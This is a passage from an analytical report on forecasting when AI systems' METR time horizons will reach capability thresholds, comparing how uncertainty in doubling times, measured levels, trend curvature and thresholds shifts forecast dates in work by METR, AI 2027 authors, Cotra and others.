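The starting year matters at least as much. For models released since 2024, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new. A forecaster in January 2026 could therefore have defended four different doubling times. The next table shows when AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours under each, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours at its release in November 2025.

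| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 days: February 2028 | 131 days: September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days: May 2027 | 89 days: February 2027 |

The dates are a year apart, although all four come largely from the same models. The current estimate, the beginning of July 2027, falls in the middle.

Errors in the level and the doubling time can also reinforce each other, because the latest model is both the starting point of the forecast and a point on the trend line. Suppose a forecaster measures the pace from two models released 36 months apart, and the true doubling time is 4.3 months. If the later model's measured horizon is twice its true value, the forecaster calculates a doubling time of 3.8 months. A threshold that is five doublings away also appears to be four away, so the forecast is about six months too early. With the correct doubling time, it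 would be 4.3 months too early. Starting the forecast from the trend line's value for today, instead of the latest model's score, reduces the problem because the line averages the errors of many models.

### When errors in the human times cancel

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but it is often the average of about four attempts, excluding failures, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it is an expert's estimate. In a reanalysis posted on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler calculated how the uncertainty in these times affects the horizons and doubling times.

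The doubling time hardly changed, and random errors in the human times made the models' intervals only 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. At the current pace, this moves the forecast date for a fixed threshold 1.3 to 2.0 months earlier. The largest effect, the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier, came from a systematic error, which makes all the human times wrong in the same direction.

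An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart, it moves the whole line up or down without changing the slope.

An error that grows with task length distorts the measured doubling time. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for data to test this. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the eight-minute ones. Growth from eight minutes to eight hours, which looks like a factor of 60 (5.9 doublings), would then really be a factor of 120 (6.9 doublings), and a measured doubling time of 4.3 months would really be 3.7 months. Estimated times could cause the opposite error if the estimators tend to exaggerate how long the longest tasks take.

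Whether a systematic error affects the crossing date depends on where the threshold comes from. Suppose every human time is twice what it should be. If a forecaster expects danger from an AI that can do one particular task in METR's collection, and uses METR's time for that task as the threshold, then the threshold and the current level are both doubled. Their ratio is still correct, and so is the date. The error also doesn't affect the date if the threshold is defined as eight times the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, because that is three doublings away with or without the error.

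The error does not cancel if the threshold comes from another source, such as the time a company's own engineers need for a project. METR says its human times are probably longer than those engineers would need. On METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as staff. If the same ratio applies, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to only 2.2 to 8 hours of an insider's work, and a threshold measured in insiders' hours is 8 to 15 months further away than the formula suggests.

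Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger discrepancy in figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For real work inside the companies, he estimated an 80%-success horizon of roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the threshold is a month of real work at such a company, that gap means AI would take 18 or 19 months longer to reach it at the current pace.

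That conversion assumes a constant gap. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. The doubling time for real work would then also be longer, and the delay would grow with the distance to the threshold. But four months is a short period for estimating a trend, and Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of employees' requests were impossible, an AI could never reach 80% success overall. Naam addresses this objection, and the comparison between the two horizons is still a strong reason to adjust METR's level before using it with a threshold set in hours of ordinary work.

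### METR's 2025 forecast of a one-month horizon

In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tested how far errors in their data could shift the forecast date of a one-month (167-hour) horizon. For each source of error, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times, refitted the trend and recorded when it reached that horizon. The central date was mid-2029, and the 80% interval was about two years wide.

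The formula gives the same central date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which was 7.65 doublings short of 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, reaching 167 hours would have taken 4.3 years from the model's release in February 2025. With so many doublings to go, a 23% error in the doubling time would have been enough to move the date by a year in either direction, while the measured level would have had to be off by a factor of 3.4 to move it as much.

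The current forecast of July 2027 is about two years before that central date. The time horizon rose from 50 minutes in February 2025 to a work-week in November 2026, which is 5.6 doublings in just under 21 months, or one every 3.7 months. The paper's doubling time was 6.8 months. Over 7.65 doublings, the difference of 3.1 months adds up to nearly 24 months, which accounts for the whole gap between the two forecasts. Error in the measured level contributed very little, since METR's later estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 60 minutes, only a quarter of a doubling higher. The result also doesn't depend much on the work-week figure. If that figure were twice the true value, the average doubling time since February 2025 would still be only 4.5 months.

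The 207-day doubling time was a good summary of the past, since METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 had barely changed by January 2026, but it was a poor guide to the next two years. Kwa and colleagues had warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the tasks represented real work, and that their analysis included neither. They also noted in the abstract that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR's announcement gave a looser range of about one to four doublings a year, which has held up better. The pace since then has been 3.2 doublings a year. But that range puts the arrival of a one-month horizon anywhere from January 2027 to late 2032.

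### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The horizon would reach somewhat under 20 hours by year-end if it kept its 2019–2025 pace of slightly less than two doublings a year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40.

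Cotra's range is 1.4 doublings wide, which was too narrow even for the information available in January. METR's first interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or 3.5 doublings. If that is a 95% interval and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 60% of the distribution, which is comparable to Cotra's range, is about 1.5 doublings wide. Her uncertainty about a horizon nearly a year away was therefore slightly smaller than METR's uncertainty about the model she started from, even though her forecast also had to account for uncertainty about the pace of progress.

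Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and by March 5 Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and gave more weight to the number of long tasks the model had completed and to examples outside METR's tests, such as AI agents writing a C compiler. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

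METR's November figure of about 40 hours matches Cotra's original 80th percentile, with six weeks of the year still to go. At the current pace the horizon will be about 52 hours on December 31. That is 2.2 times her January median and about half the minimum of her March guess. (The comparison is loose, because METR has changed its tasks since she made both forecasts.)

The two misses seem to have different causes. In January the starting level was about right, but her median implied a doubling time of nearly six months, which was too slow. In March, a doubling time of 3.6 months from 12 hours would have given 96 hours at the end of the year, close to her new guess. The pace in that guess was therefore reasonable, and the 12-hour starting level is more likely to be wrong. At the same pace, 40 hours on November 20 implies about 6.5 hours in early February, which is inside METR's interval for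 Opus 4.6 but near the bottom. Counting back from GPT-6 Astra's release instead of November 20 would make that figure somewhat higher, and progress may also have slowed for part of the year.

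## How a curved trend shrinks or stretches the effect of an uncertain threshold

So far this report has treated the doubling time as constant, though researchers may measure it badly. It could also change as AI improves. If doublings get shorter, AI passes through the upper part of a threshold range quickly, and even enormous uncertainty about the threshold may add only a year of uncertainty to the forecast. If doublings get longer, the same uncertainty about the threshold can add decades.

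### Doublings that shorten or lengthen

Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast allowed for a curved trend. In each run of the simulation, every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), the same time (exponential), or 10% more (subexponential). Lifland gave the three cases probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%.

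Lifland and Jurkovic took the case where doubling times shorten seriously for two reasons. First, METR's doubling time for 2024–2025 was about 3.5 months, half the figure for 2019–2025, although it was based on few models. Second, for people, going from one-day to two-day tasks seems harder than going from one-month to two-month tasks, because someone who can plan and correct a month of work can usually manage a second month. They weren't sure that this applies to AIs, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

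Let $r$ be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before, so that $r$ is 0.9, 1 or 1.1. If the first doubling takes $D$, the next takes $Dr$ and the one after that $Dr^2$. The time for $n$ doublings is

$$T = D + Dr + Dr^2 + \dots + Dr^{n-1}$$

Multiplying this sum by $r$ moves every term one place along, so subtracting $rT$ from $T$ cancels everything except $D$ at the start and $Dr^n$ at the end. Dividing what is left by $1-r$ gives

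$$T = D \times \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

When $r$ is exactly 1, the sum is simply $nD$, as before.

The forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for the best AI in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs ran from one work-month to 1,200 work-years, which is 9.4 to 23.2 doublings above 15 minutes. His median was ten work-years, or 16.3 doublings.

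| Each doubling takes | One work-month | Ten work-years | 1,200 work-years | Width of date range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | July 2027 | March 2028 | August 2028 | 13 months |
| The same time | September 2028 | April 2031 | November 2033 | 62 months |
| 10% more time | August 2030 | February 2039 | August 2055 | 300 months |

The threshold range is the same in every row, but the date range is 13 months wide in one and 25 years wide in another.

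(These dates are not Lifland's forecasts, because his model also let AI speed up research and added time for making the AI fast and cheap. With all of that included and every setting at its median, the AI Futures Project puts the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential.)

A curved trend also makes the date range lopsided. Each end of Lifland's interval is a factor of 120 from his median, so under exponential growth the earliest and latest dates are both 31 months from the middle one. If each doubling takes less time than the last, a threshold at the low end makes the date nearly nine months earlier, while one at the high end makes it only four months later. If each doubling takes more time, the low end makes the date about eight and a half years earlier and the high end more than sixteen years later. A forecaster who gives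 slowing growth even a 10% chance can therefore end up with a long tail of late dates.

The earlier rule that only the ratio between the ends of a threshold range matters, wherever the range lies, also fails on a curve. If the lower end is $a$ doublings away and the range is $w$ doublings wide, the width of the date range is

$$D \times r^a \times \frac{1-r^w}{1-r}$$

The factor $r^a$ shrinks the date range when the thresholds are distant and $r$ is below 1. Jurkovic's interval, from 16 to 4,000 hours, is 8 doublings wide and starts 6 doublings above 15 minutes. Lifland's is 13.8 doublings wide and starts 9.4 doublings above 15 minutes. With $r = 0.9$, Jurkovic's interval gives a date range of 13.6 months, slightly wider than the 12.8 months from Lifland's, because it starts closer and so shrinks less. On this trend, Jurkovic's much greater certainty about the threshold would not have made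 him more certain about the date.

### How AI could reach an infinite threshold

When $r$ is below 1, $r^n$ approaches zero as the number of doublings grows, and the total time approaches $D/(1-r)$. With $r = 0.9$ that limit is $10D$, or 45 months in the example, so AI would pass every threshold, even an infinite one, by December 2028. Being unsure whether the threshold is 1,200 work-years or infinite would therefore add less than four months of uncertainty to the date. Under exponential growth, AI reaches 1,200 work-years in 2033 and never reaches an infinite threshold.

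Both results depend heavily on the 10% figure, which was a guess. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the limit is 90 months and Lifland's range spans 28 months of dates. If each takes 20% less, the limit is 22.5 months and the range spans less than three months. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model to treat the rate of shortening as uncertain, and to make shortening more likely to begin as the horizon grows instead of fixing its probability at the start. The first change moved his median date about one month later, and the second moved it about five months later.

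A real process also can't run through infinitely many doublings. The rule implies that after 50 doublings, AI's horizon doubles every 17 hours. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a more believable path for AI that improves itself. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers, then superexponentially as AI takes over more of the research, and then exponentially again at the pace of machines, until it reaches some absolute limit. A formula for superexponential growth can fit only the middle phase, and probably not all of it, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end of that phase.

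Suppose the doubling time shrinks by 10% with each doubling until it reaches one month, after about 14 doublings, and then stays there. With this limit, AI reaches 1,200 work-years in 44 months instead of 41, and the date range widens from 13 months to 16. The range therefore stays narrow under a realistic limit on speed, but AI can no longer reach an infinite threshold in a finite time.

### Whether the horizon has to become infinite

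The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential trend mainly for theoretical reasons. It expects that some AI will eventually be a better choice than a person for tasks of every length. That AI's horizon would be infinite under the interpretation Kokotajlo called natural, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. A January 2026 note from METR calls this a good argument, although METR's own extrapolations are exponential.

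Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when the trend will bend or how sharply. Kokotajlo accepts that the trend could stay straight for years and then jump. AI may cross a threshold set at a one-month horizon long before the bend.

The argument is also easy to misuse as a reason for earlier dates. A forecaster who first thinks a ten-year horizon is enough for an automated coder, and then decides that an infinite one is necessary, has raised the threshold. That forecaster should expect a later date unless there is separate evidence that growth is about to speed up.

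*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, a LessWrong post, objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If AI can't become superintelligent without faster-than-exponential growth, then either growth will speed up or AI won't become superintelligent on its present path. According to the post, the second is more likely, although AI may soon change paths.

It also makes the point from Lifland and Jurkovic's footnote that even a superintelligence could have a finite horizon under METR's definition, perhaps thousands, millions or billions of years. The post says such horizons would take a while to reach under exponential growth. A billion work-years is less than 36 doublings above today's work-week, which would take under 11 years at the present pace of 3.6 months per doubling, though nobody should expect that pace to last so long. If METR's definition is the right one, the trend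 could stay straight all the way to superintelligence.

Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about difficulty is a better reason to expect a bend, because it concerns how AIs work and is testable. An AI that can do a week of real work might be able to do a year of it by linking many such weeks together. But the post notes that evidence from people transfers badly to AIs. A week-long trial helps employers choose someone for a job lasting years because people who do well in the trial usually do well in the job. AIs can already pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs.

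METR's day-long tasks also resemble work trials more than ordinary days at work. AI's measured horizon may therefore be several months by the time it can do a week of real work, and METR's chart would show any bend only at that point. The post still calls superexponential growth "pretty plausible", above all for research inside AI companies, where few projects seem to last much longer than a year.

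### Curves that agree about the past

Measurements have done little to show which way the trend curves, if at all, because the possible curves separate slowly. In the example above, a year of progress brings 2.5 doublings if doubling times lengthen, 2.7 if they stay the same and 2.9 if they shorten. The largest difference is 0.4 doublings, while METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 3.6 doublings wide.

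After 21 months the numbers of doublings are 4.0, 4.7 and 6.0. METR's 50% horizon actually rose by 5.6 doublings between February 2025 and November 2026. That is closest to the shortening rule's 6.0, but a straight line with a doubling time of 3.7 months fits equally well. The shortening rule implies a current doubling time of 2.4 months, well below the 3.6 months that METR measured. This gap is only weak evidence against the rule, because METR's figure comes from models released over a longer period, and the rule's own average over the 21 months is 3.5 months.

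Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed METR's results with a Bayesian version of the method examiners use to score tests. The method estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together, so two tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty. Moss then fitted four shapes to the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which is equivalent to a horizon that grows exponentially; a quadratic curve, which bends upwards; a power law, which can bend either way; and a saturating curve, which levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well and scored similarly at predicting results left out of the fitting.

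The table gives the average date at which each curve crosses a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Shape | One month | 125 years | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) | 46 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) | 29 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) | 25 |
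| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

(A month here seems to be a calendar month of about 720 hours, since a work-month of 167 hours would give earlier dates at Moss's doubling time. The ratio between the two thresholds is 1,500 in either case.)

That ratio is 10.6 doublings, which take 46 months on the straight line but only 25 on the quadratic curve. Switching from the straight line to the quadratic curve makes the crossing date ten months earlier for the nearer threshold and 31 months earlier for the farther one. On the saturating curve, AI never crosses a threshold above the ceiling, so uncertainty about the threshold makes it uncertain whether AI will ever cross it.

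Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Fitting it to METR's data hardly changed Moss's starting assumption about that date, so the data contain almost no information about when, or whether, the horizon becomes infinite. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

The reanalysis also shows how a curve reduces the effect of uncertainty about the definition of a horizon. Moss compared two meanings of an 80% horizon: success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, and success on a task drawn at random, which is a harder test because a few very difficult tasks pull the average down. Switching to the harder meaning delays a one-month horizon by 20 months on the straight line and by 11 on the quadratic curve. Kwa replied that Moss's two versions gave one leading model 80% horizons of about 110 minutes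 and 5 minutes, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The size of the gap between the two definitions is therefore disputed, but on either trend, a definition that lowers every measured horizon has the same effect as a higher threshold.

Kwa also commented that the main analysis left out METR's older data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves with all the data and found their scores even closer together, partly because progress sped up around 2024 and no single smooth curve fits that change well.

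In the same month, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also argued for a curve that levels off, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons up to November 2025 and estimated that its steepest point, after which growth slows, was in June 2025. METR had tried the same kind of curve and placed that point far in the future.

This sigmoid has since failed. It levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, and the best horizon in mid-2025 was about two hours, so its ceiling was roughly four hours. Even the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above five hours. The fitting method probably contributed, since it minimized errors in the horizon instead of its logarithm. An error of one hour on the latest model then counts for far more than a tenfold error on a model whose horizon is measured in seconds.

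Ge and colleagues' more general argument is harder to dismiss. They suggest that capability is the product of several technologies, each of which grows quickly and then levels off. They prove that if the technologies take off one after another, capability grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last one matures, and then flattens. On this view, training models to reason took over just as gains from larger models were fading. A steady trend so far could still be followed by a plateau soon, unless developers keep finding new technologies. The estimated turning point for reasoning is June 2026, and the five months of measurements since then are too few to test it. Ge and colleagues present this as a sign that forecasts are fragile, and still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

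### Steady ability and uneven tasks

A horizon's growth can also speed up while AI improves at a steady pace. In the re-estimate of 26 AIs' horizons described earlier, Nguyen and Fithian separated horizon growth from AI improvement by fitting a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is why the step from 3 minutes to 30 was so much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

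After rescaling, the AIs' estimated abilities were almost identical to the horizons on METR's logarithmic chart, so ability has risen about as steadily as METR's line. If that continues, the horizon's future growth depends on how difficulty increases with task length. The horizon will grow superexponentially over task lengths where difficulty barely rises, and slow down where difficulty rises steeply.

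Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about one-month and two-month tasks implies that the difficulty curve flattens at long lengths. Between 30 minutes and about 30 hours, where the range ends, the curve has stayed close to straight, with no sign of flattening near the top. That is some evidence against their prediction, though the range doesn't reach month-long tasks and METR has mostly estimated rather than measured the human times for its longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must continue in a straight line for longer tasks, and point out that a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't detect a bend.

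### The curvature setting in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has a setting called the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, which plays the same role as $r$ but compares the effective compute that successive doublings require, not the calendar time. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa reports that changing this setting alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

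One setting can matter so much partly because the threshold is far away. Lifland's requirement of 125 work-years is about 18 doublings above the 42-minute horizon in Kwa's reply to Moss. If each doubling takes 10% less progress than the last, the nineteenth takes 15% as much as the first. If each takes 10% more, the nineteenth takes more than five times as much as the first. With only two or three doublings left, the same setting would hardly affect the date.

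Kwa doesn't think a forecast should depend so heavily on the trend's curvature, because he thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine it. If one team extended METR's task collection with year-long tasks that include a manager's feedback, and another team used year-long tasks without it, the trend might bend up on one collection and stay straight on the other. The "true" curvature therefore depends partly on tasks that nobody has written. Kwa's own model deliberately leaves out superexponential growth.

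Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo tried a straight trend, meaning exponential growth, in December 2025, when his median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029. Switching to exponential growth with his other settings unchanged moved the median to 2034. Also using the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brought it back to 2030.

However, he doubted that he should have left the other settings unchanged. Someone who chooses an exponential trend has to give up the interpretation in which a fully capable AI has an infinite horizon, and a different interpretation may call for a different threshold. Because the threshold and the curvature are linked, a forecaster who draws them independently will produce some combinations that make no sense, such as an effectively infinite threshold on a trend that can never reach it.

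Kokotajlo also leaned against the view that the recent speed-up was the start of a superexponential curve. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some with no theoretical reason to grow superexponentially. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had begun to use much more *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He expected progress to slow towards its long-run average once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown. But AI's growing help with research could also be keeping the pace up, even if the difficulty of long tasks hasn't changed. METR thinks this help is behind most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

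Kokotajlo now requires a time horizon of one work-year for the automated coder, while Lifland's last stated figure was 125 work-years. Starting from an 80% horizon of eight hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach Lifland's threshold 25 months after Kokotajlo's if the doubling time stays constant, eight months after if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and six years after if each takes 10% more. Only measurements at much longer horizons can show which case applies, and those are the most expensive. Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027, when it might no longer be possible to distinguish steady exponential growth from growth toward an infinite horizon.

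## Whether the threshold or the trend contributes more to forecast error

A research group with a limited budget can pay for better measurements of AI progress or for more research on which capability level is dangerous. The better choice depends on whether the trend or the threshold adds more uncertainty to the date when AI is forecast to reach that level. If growth is exponential, a short calculation shows which one does.

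### Splitting the variance

The time until the crossing is $T = D \times N$. If the forecaster's doubling time is wrong by a small amount $\Delta D$ and the number of doublings remaining is wrong by $\Delta N$, the date is wrong by about

$$\Delta T \approx D\,\Delta N + N\,\Delta D$$

Statisticians usually measure spread by the *variance*, which is the square of the standard deviation. Squaring the right-hand side and averaging over all the possible errors gives a term for the threshold, a term for the doubling time and a cross term. If the two errors are independent, the cross term averages to zero, which leaves

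$$\text{Var}(T) \approx D^2\sigma_N^2 + N^2\sigma_D^2$$

Here $\sigma_N$ is the standard deviation of the threshold in doublings, treating the current level as exact for now, and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the doubling time in months. (The exact formula also includes $\sigma_N^2\sigma_D^2$, which adds less than a tenth in the widest example below.) The threshold contributes more than the doubling time when

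$$\frac{\sigma_N}{N} > \frac{\sigma_D}{D}$$

that is, when the threshold's standard deviation is a larger fraction of the distance left than the doubling time's is of the doubling time.

Suppose a threshold is five doublings away with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the doubling time is 3.6 months with a standard deviation of 10%. The threshold contributes 3.6 months of uncertainty and the doubling time contributes 1.8 months. The combined uncertainty, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 4.0 months, and the threshold accounts for 80% of the variance. If the doubling time is seven months with the same 10% standard deviation, both contributions nearly double and the threshold's share is still 80%. Faster growth makes the date less uncertain in months, but it doesn't change which source of error is larger.

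The shares depend on how far AI is from the threshold. If the same threshold were ten doublings away, uncertainty about the threshold and uncertainty about the doubling time would each contribute half of the variance. At twenty doublings, the threshold's share would be only 20%. As AI approaches a threshold, an error in the doubling time accumulates over fewer doublings, while uncertainty about the threshold stays the same until someone learns more about it.

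### The split for AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast is a good test case because it gives intervals for both the doubling time and the threshold. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. They weighed METR's long-run trend of about 7 months, which rests on more data, against two faster recent trends. METR's trend from 2024 onward was 3.5 months, and the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from public software projects, was 2.5 months.

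The top of that interval is 3.6 times the bottom, which on a logarithmic scale is a standard deviation of about 50%, or 2.25 months. Lifland's threshold interval has a standard deviation of 5.4 doublings, and Jurkovic's has a standard deviation of 3.1. The table shows the split in standard deviations, in months, measured from the forecast's starting level, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

| Forecaster | Doublings remaining | From the threshold | From the doubling time | Combined | Threshold's share of the variance |
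|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 16.3 | 24 | 37 | 44 | 30% |
| Jurkovic | 10.0 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 28% |

Lifland's threshold interval ran from one work-month to 1,200 work-years, yet it accounted for less than a third of the variance in his forecast. His threshold was so far away that uncertainty about the doubling time contributed more. Jurkovic's threshold was much less uncertain but also much closer, so it accounted for nearly the same share of the variance.

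Removing a source of uncertainty narrows a forecast by a smaller percentage than that source's share of the variance. Knowing the exact threshold would have reduced the standard deviation of Lifland's forecast only from 44 months to 37, while knowing the exact doubling time would have reduced it to 24.

The split leaves out much of their simulation, such as growth that speeds up or slows down and the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap. A standard deviation of 44 months implies an 80% interval a little over nine years wide, while Lifland's simulated interval ran from October 2025 to 2039, more than 13 years. The omissions therefore matter, especially for late dates.

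### The break-even distance

METR's 2025 forecast of a one-month horizon had no threshold uncertainty at all, since it asked only when AI would reach 167 hours. Its 80% interval was about 24 months wide. Suppose someone had used it to forecast a danger whose threshold was known only to within one order of magnitude, with an 80% interval from 53 to 530 hours. At the paper's doubling time, that range spans 23 months. The combined width is

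$$\sqrt{24^2 + 23^2} \approx 33 \text{ months}$$

If uncertainty about the threshold is as large as all the errors METR simulated combined, including it widens the forecast interval by only about 40%. If the threshold could be ten times higher or lower, that uncertainty alone would produce an interval of 45 months. Including the other errors would widen it to 51 months, so even eliminating them would narrow the forecast by only 6 months.

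The two sources of error contribute equally when

$$N = \frac{\sigma_N}{\sigma_D / D}$$

For nearer thresholds, the threshold contributes more, and for more distant ones, the doubling time does. The table gives this break-even distance in doublings.

| 80% interval for the threshold spans | Doubling time uncertain by 10.5% | By 25% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | 12 | 5 | 2.6 |
| A factor of 100 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
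| A factor of 1,000 | 37 | 16 | 8 |

The 10.5% comes from treating METR's January 2026 range for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, as a 95% interval. The 50% comes from AI 2027. If the threshold is known to within a factor of ten, the break-even point is 12 doublings with the first figure and 2.6 with the second. Starting from a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, 12 doublings gives a horizon of about 80 work-years, and 2.6 gives about six work-weeks.

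METR's interval is too narrow for forecasting because it measures uncertainty about the past trend, while a forecast depends on the future one. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which implies a standard deviation of about 9%. The horizon then doubled about every 3.7 months, nearly five standard deviations from the estimate. AI 2027's median of 4.5 months was too long by less than half of its standard deviation. A single outcome can't show that a standard deviation of 50% is right, and it may be too large now that there are more data, but 10% is clearly too small for a forecast that runs several years ahead.

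### The split at today's level

Since March 2025, AI has completed about five of the doublings in the AI 2027 forecast. If the best AI's 80% horizon is now eight hours, Lifland's original median threshold is 11.3 doublings away and Jurkovic's is 5.0. The next table shows the threshold's share of the variance, with their threshold intervals unchanged.

| Threshold estimate | March 2025, doubling time uncertain by 50% | November 2026, by 50% | November 2026, by 25% | November 2026, by 10.5% |
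|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 30% | 48% | 78% | 95% |
| Jurkovic | 28% | 61% | 86% | 97% |

In 2025, uncertainty about the doubling time clearly contributed more to forecast error than uncertainty about the threshold, for both Jurkovic's estimate and Lifland's. Now the threshold contributes more for Jurkovic's estimate, whichever column is right. It also contributes more for Lifland's, unless the doubling time is still as uncertain as it was in 2025.

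The calculations so far have treated the current level as exact. Error in that level, like error in the threshold, changes the number of doublings remaining, so $\sigma_N^2$ becomes the sum of the two variances. If the threshold is one month, known to within a factor of ten, the current level is 40 hours, measured no better than Claude Opus 4.6's was, and the doubling time is uncertain by 25%, then the threshold contributes a standard deviation of 4.7 months, the current level 3.3 and the doubling time 1.9. These are about 60%, 30% and 10% of the variance. The combined standard deviation is six months, while the central forecast is that AI will reach the threshold in only 7.4 months.

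Some of the error in the level comes from the choice of curve. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that its logistic curve is very sensitive to how AIs do on very easy tasks, which tends to make the fitted slope too shallow. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. At the current pace, switching curves would move the forecast date up to two months later for a threshold set at 50% success and up to 3.6 months earlier for one set at 80%. The mix of tasks adds more error. METR had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and estimated that the resulting error is often a factor of two in either direction.

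### What larger models found

The AI Futures Project found in a basic sensitivity analysis that a few of its model's 33 parameters matter much more than the rest. Its website has a slider for each of the five most influential ones. The largest effect Kwa reports is 21 years, from the curvature setting.

That result points to the trend as the larger source of error only if the forecaster measures capability in time horizons, because the curvature setting then describes the trend. The model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so if the forecaster measures capability in effective compute, the same setting helps to determine the threshold. The choice of measure changes the split between threshold and trend but not the total uncertainty about the date.

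In the eight-parameter model that METR published in February 2026, Kwa varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random, and found that two parameters delay the date of 99% automation most. One is $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in METR's success curve), which sets how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. The other is $1/v$, which sets how much more effective compute AI needs to take over a larger share of the work. The remaining parameters had modest effects.

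$\beta$ counts as part of the trend and $1/v$ as part of the threshold. Kwa's range for $1/v$ is 1.5 to 4.2, though his METR colleague David Rein would raise the low end to 2.1. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the low end of Kwa's range and about 240 million times as much at the high end. In the model, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that pace held, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end.

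That is a spread of nearly five years from one parameter, and $\beta$ has a comparable influence. Kwa found that setting $\beta$ at 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives a date of 2034, and that $1/v$ alone pushes the date into 2036 only if it exceeds 3.6. Only high values of both would give a later date. Neither input therefore clearly contributes more to forecast error in this model, which is roughly what the simple split would predict for a distant threshold when both are this uncertain.

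### Whether "external validity" is threshold uncertainty

METR's 2025 interval left out future changes in the trend and *external validity*, which is whether results on METR's tasks carry over to real work. The first is uncertainty about the trend, but external validity could count as uncertainty about either the trend or the threshold.

Let $V$ be the measured horizon divided by the horizon on real work. An AI that can do a month of real work then has a measured horizon of $V$ months, so the threshold on METR's scale is

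$$\log_2 H^* = \log_2 H^*_{\text{real}} + \log_2 V$$

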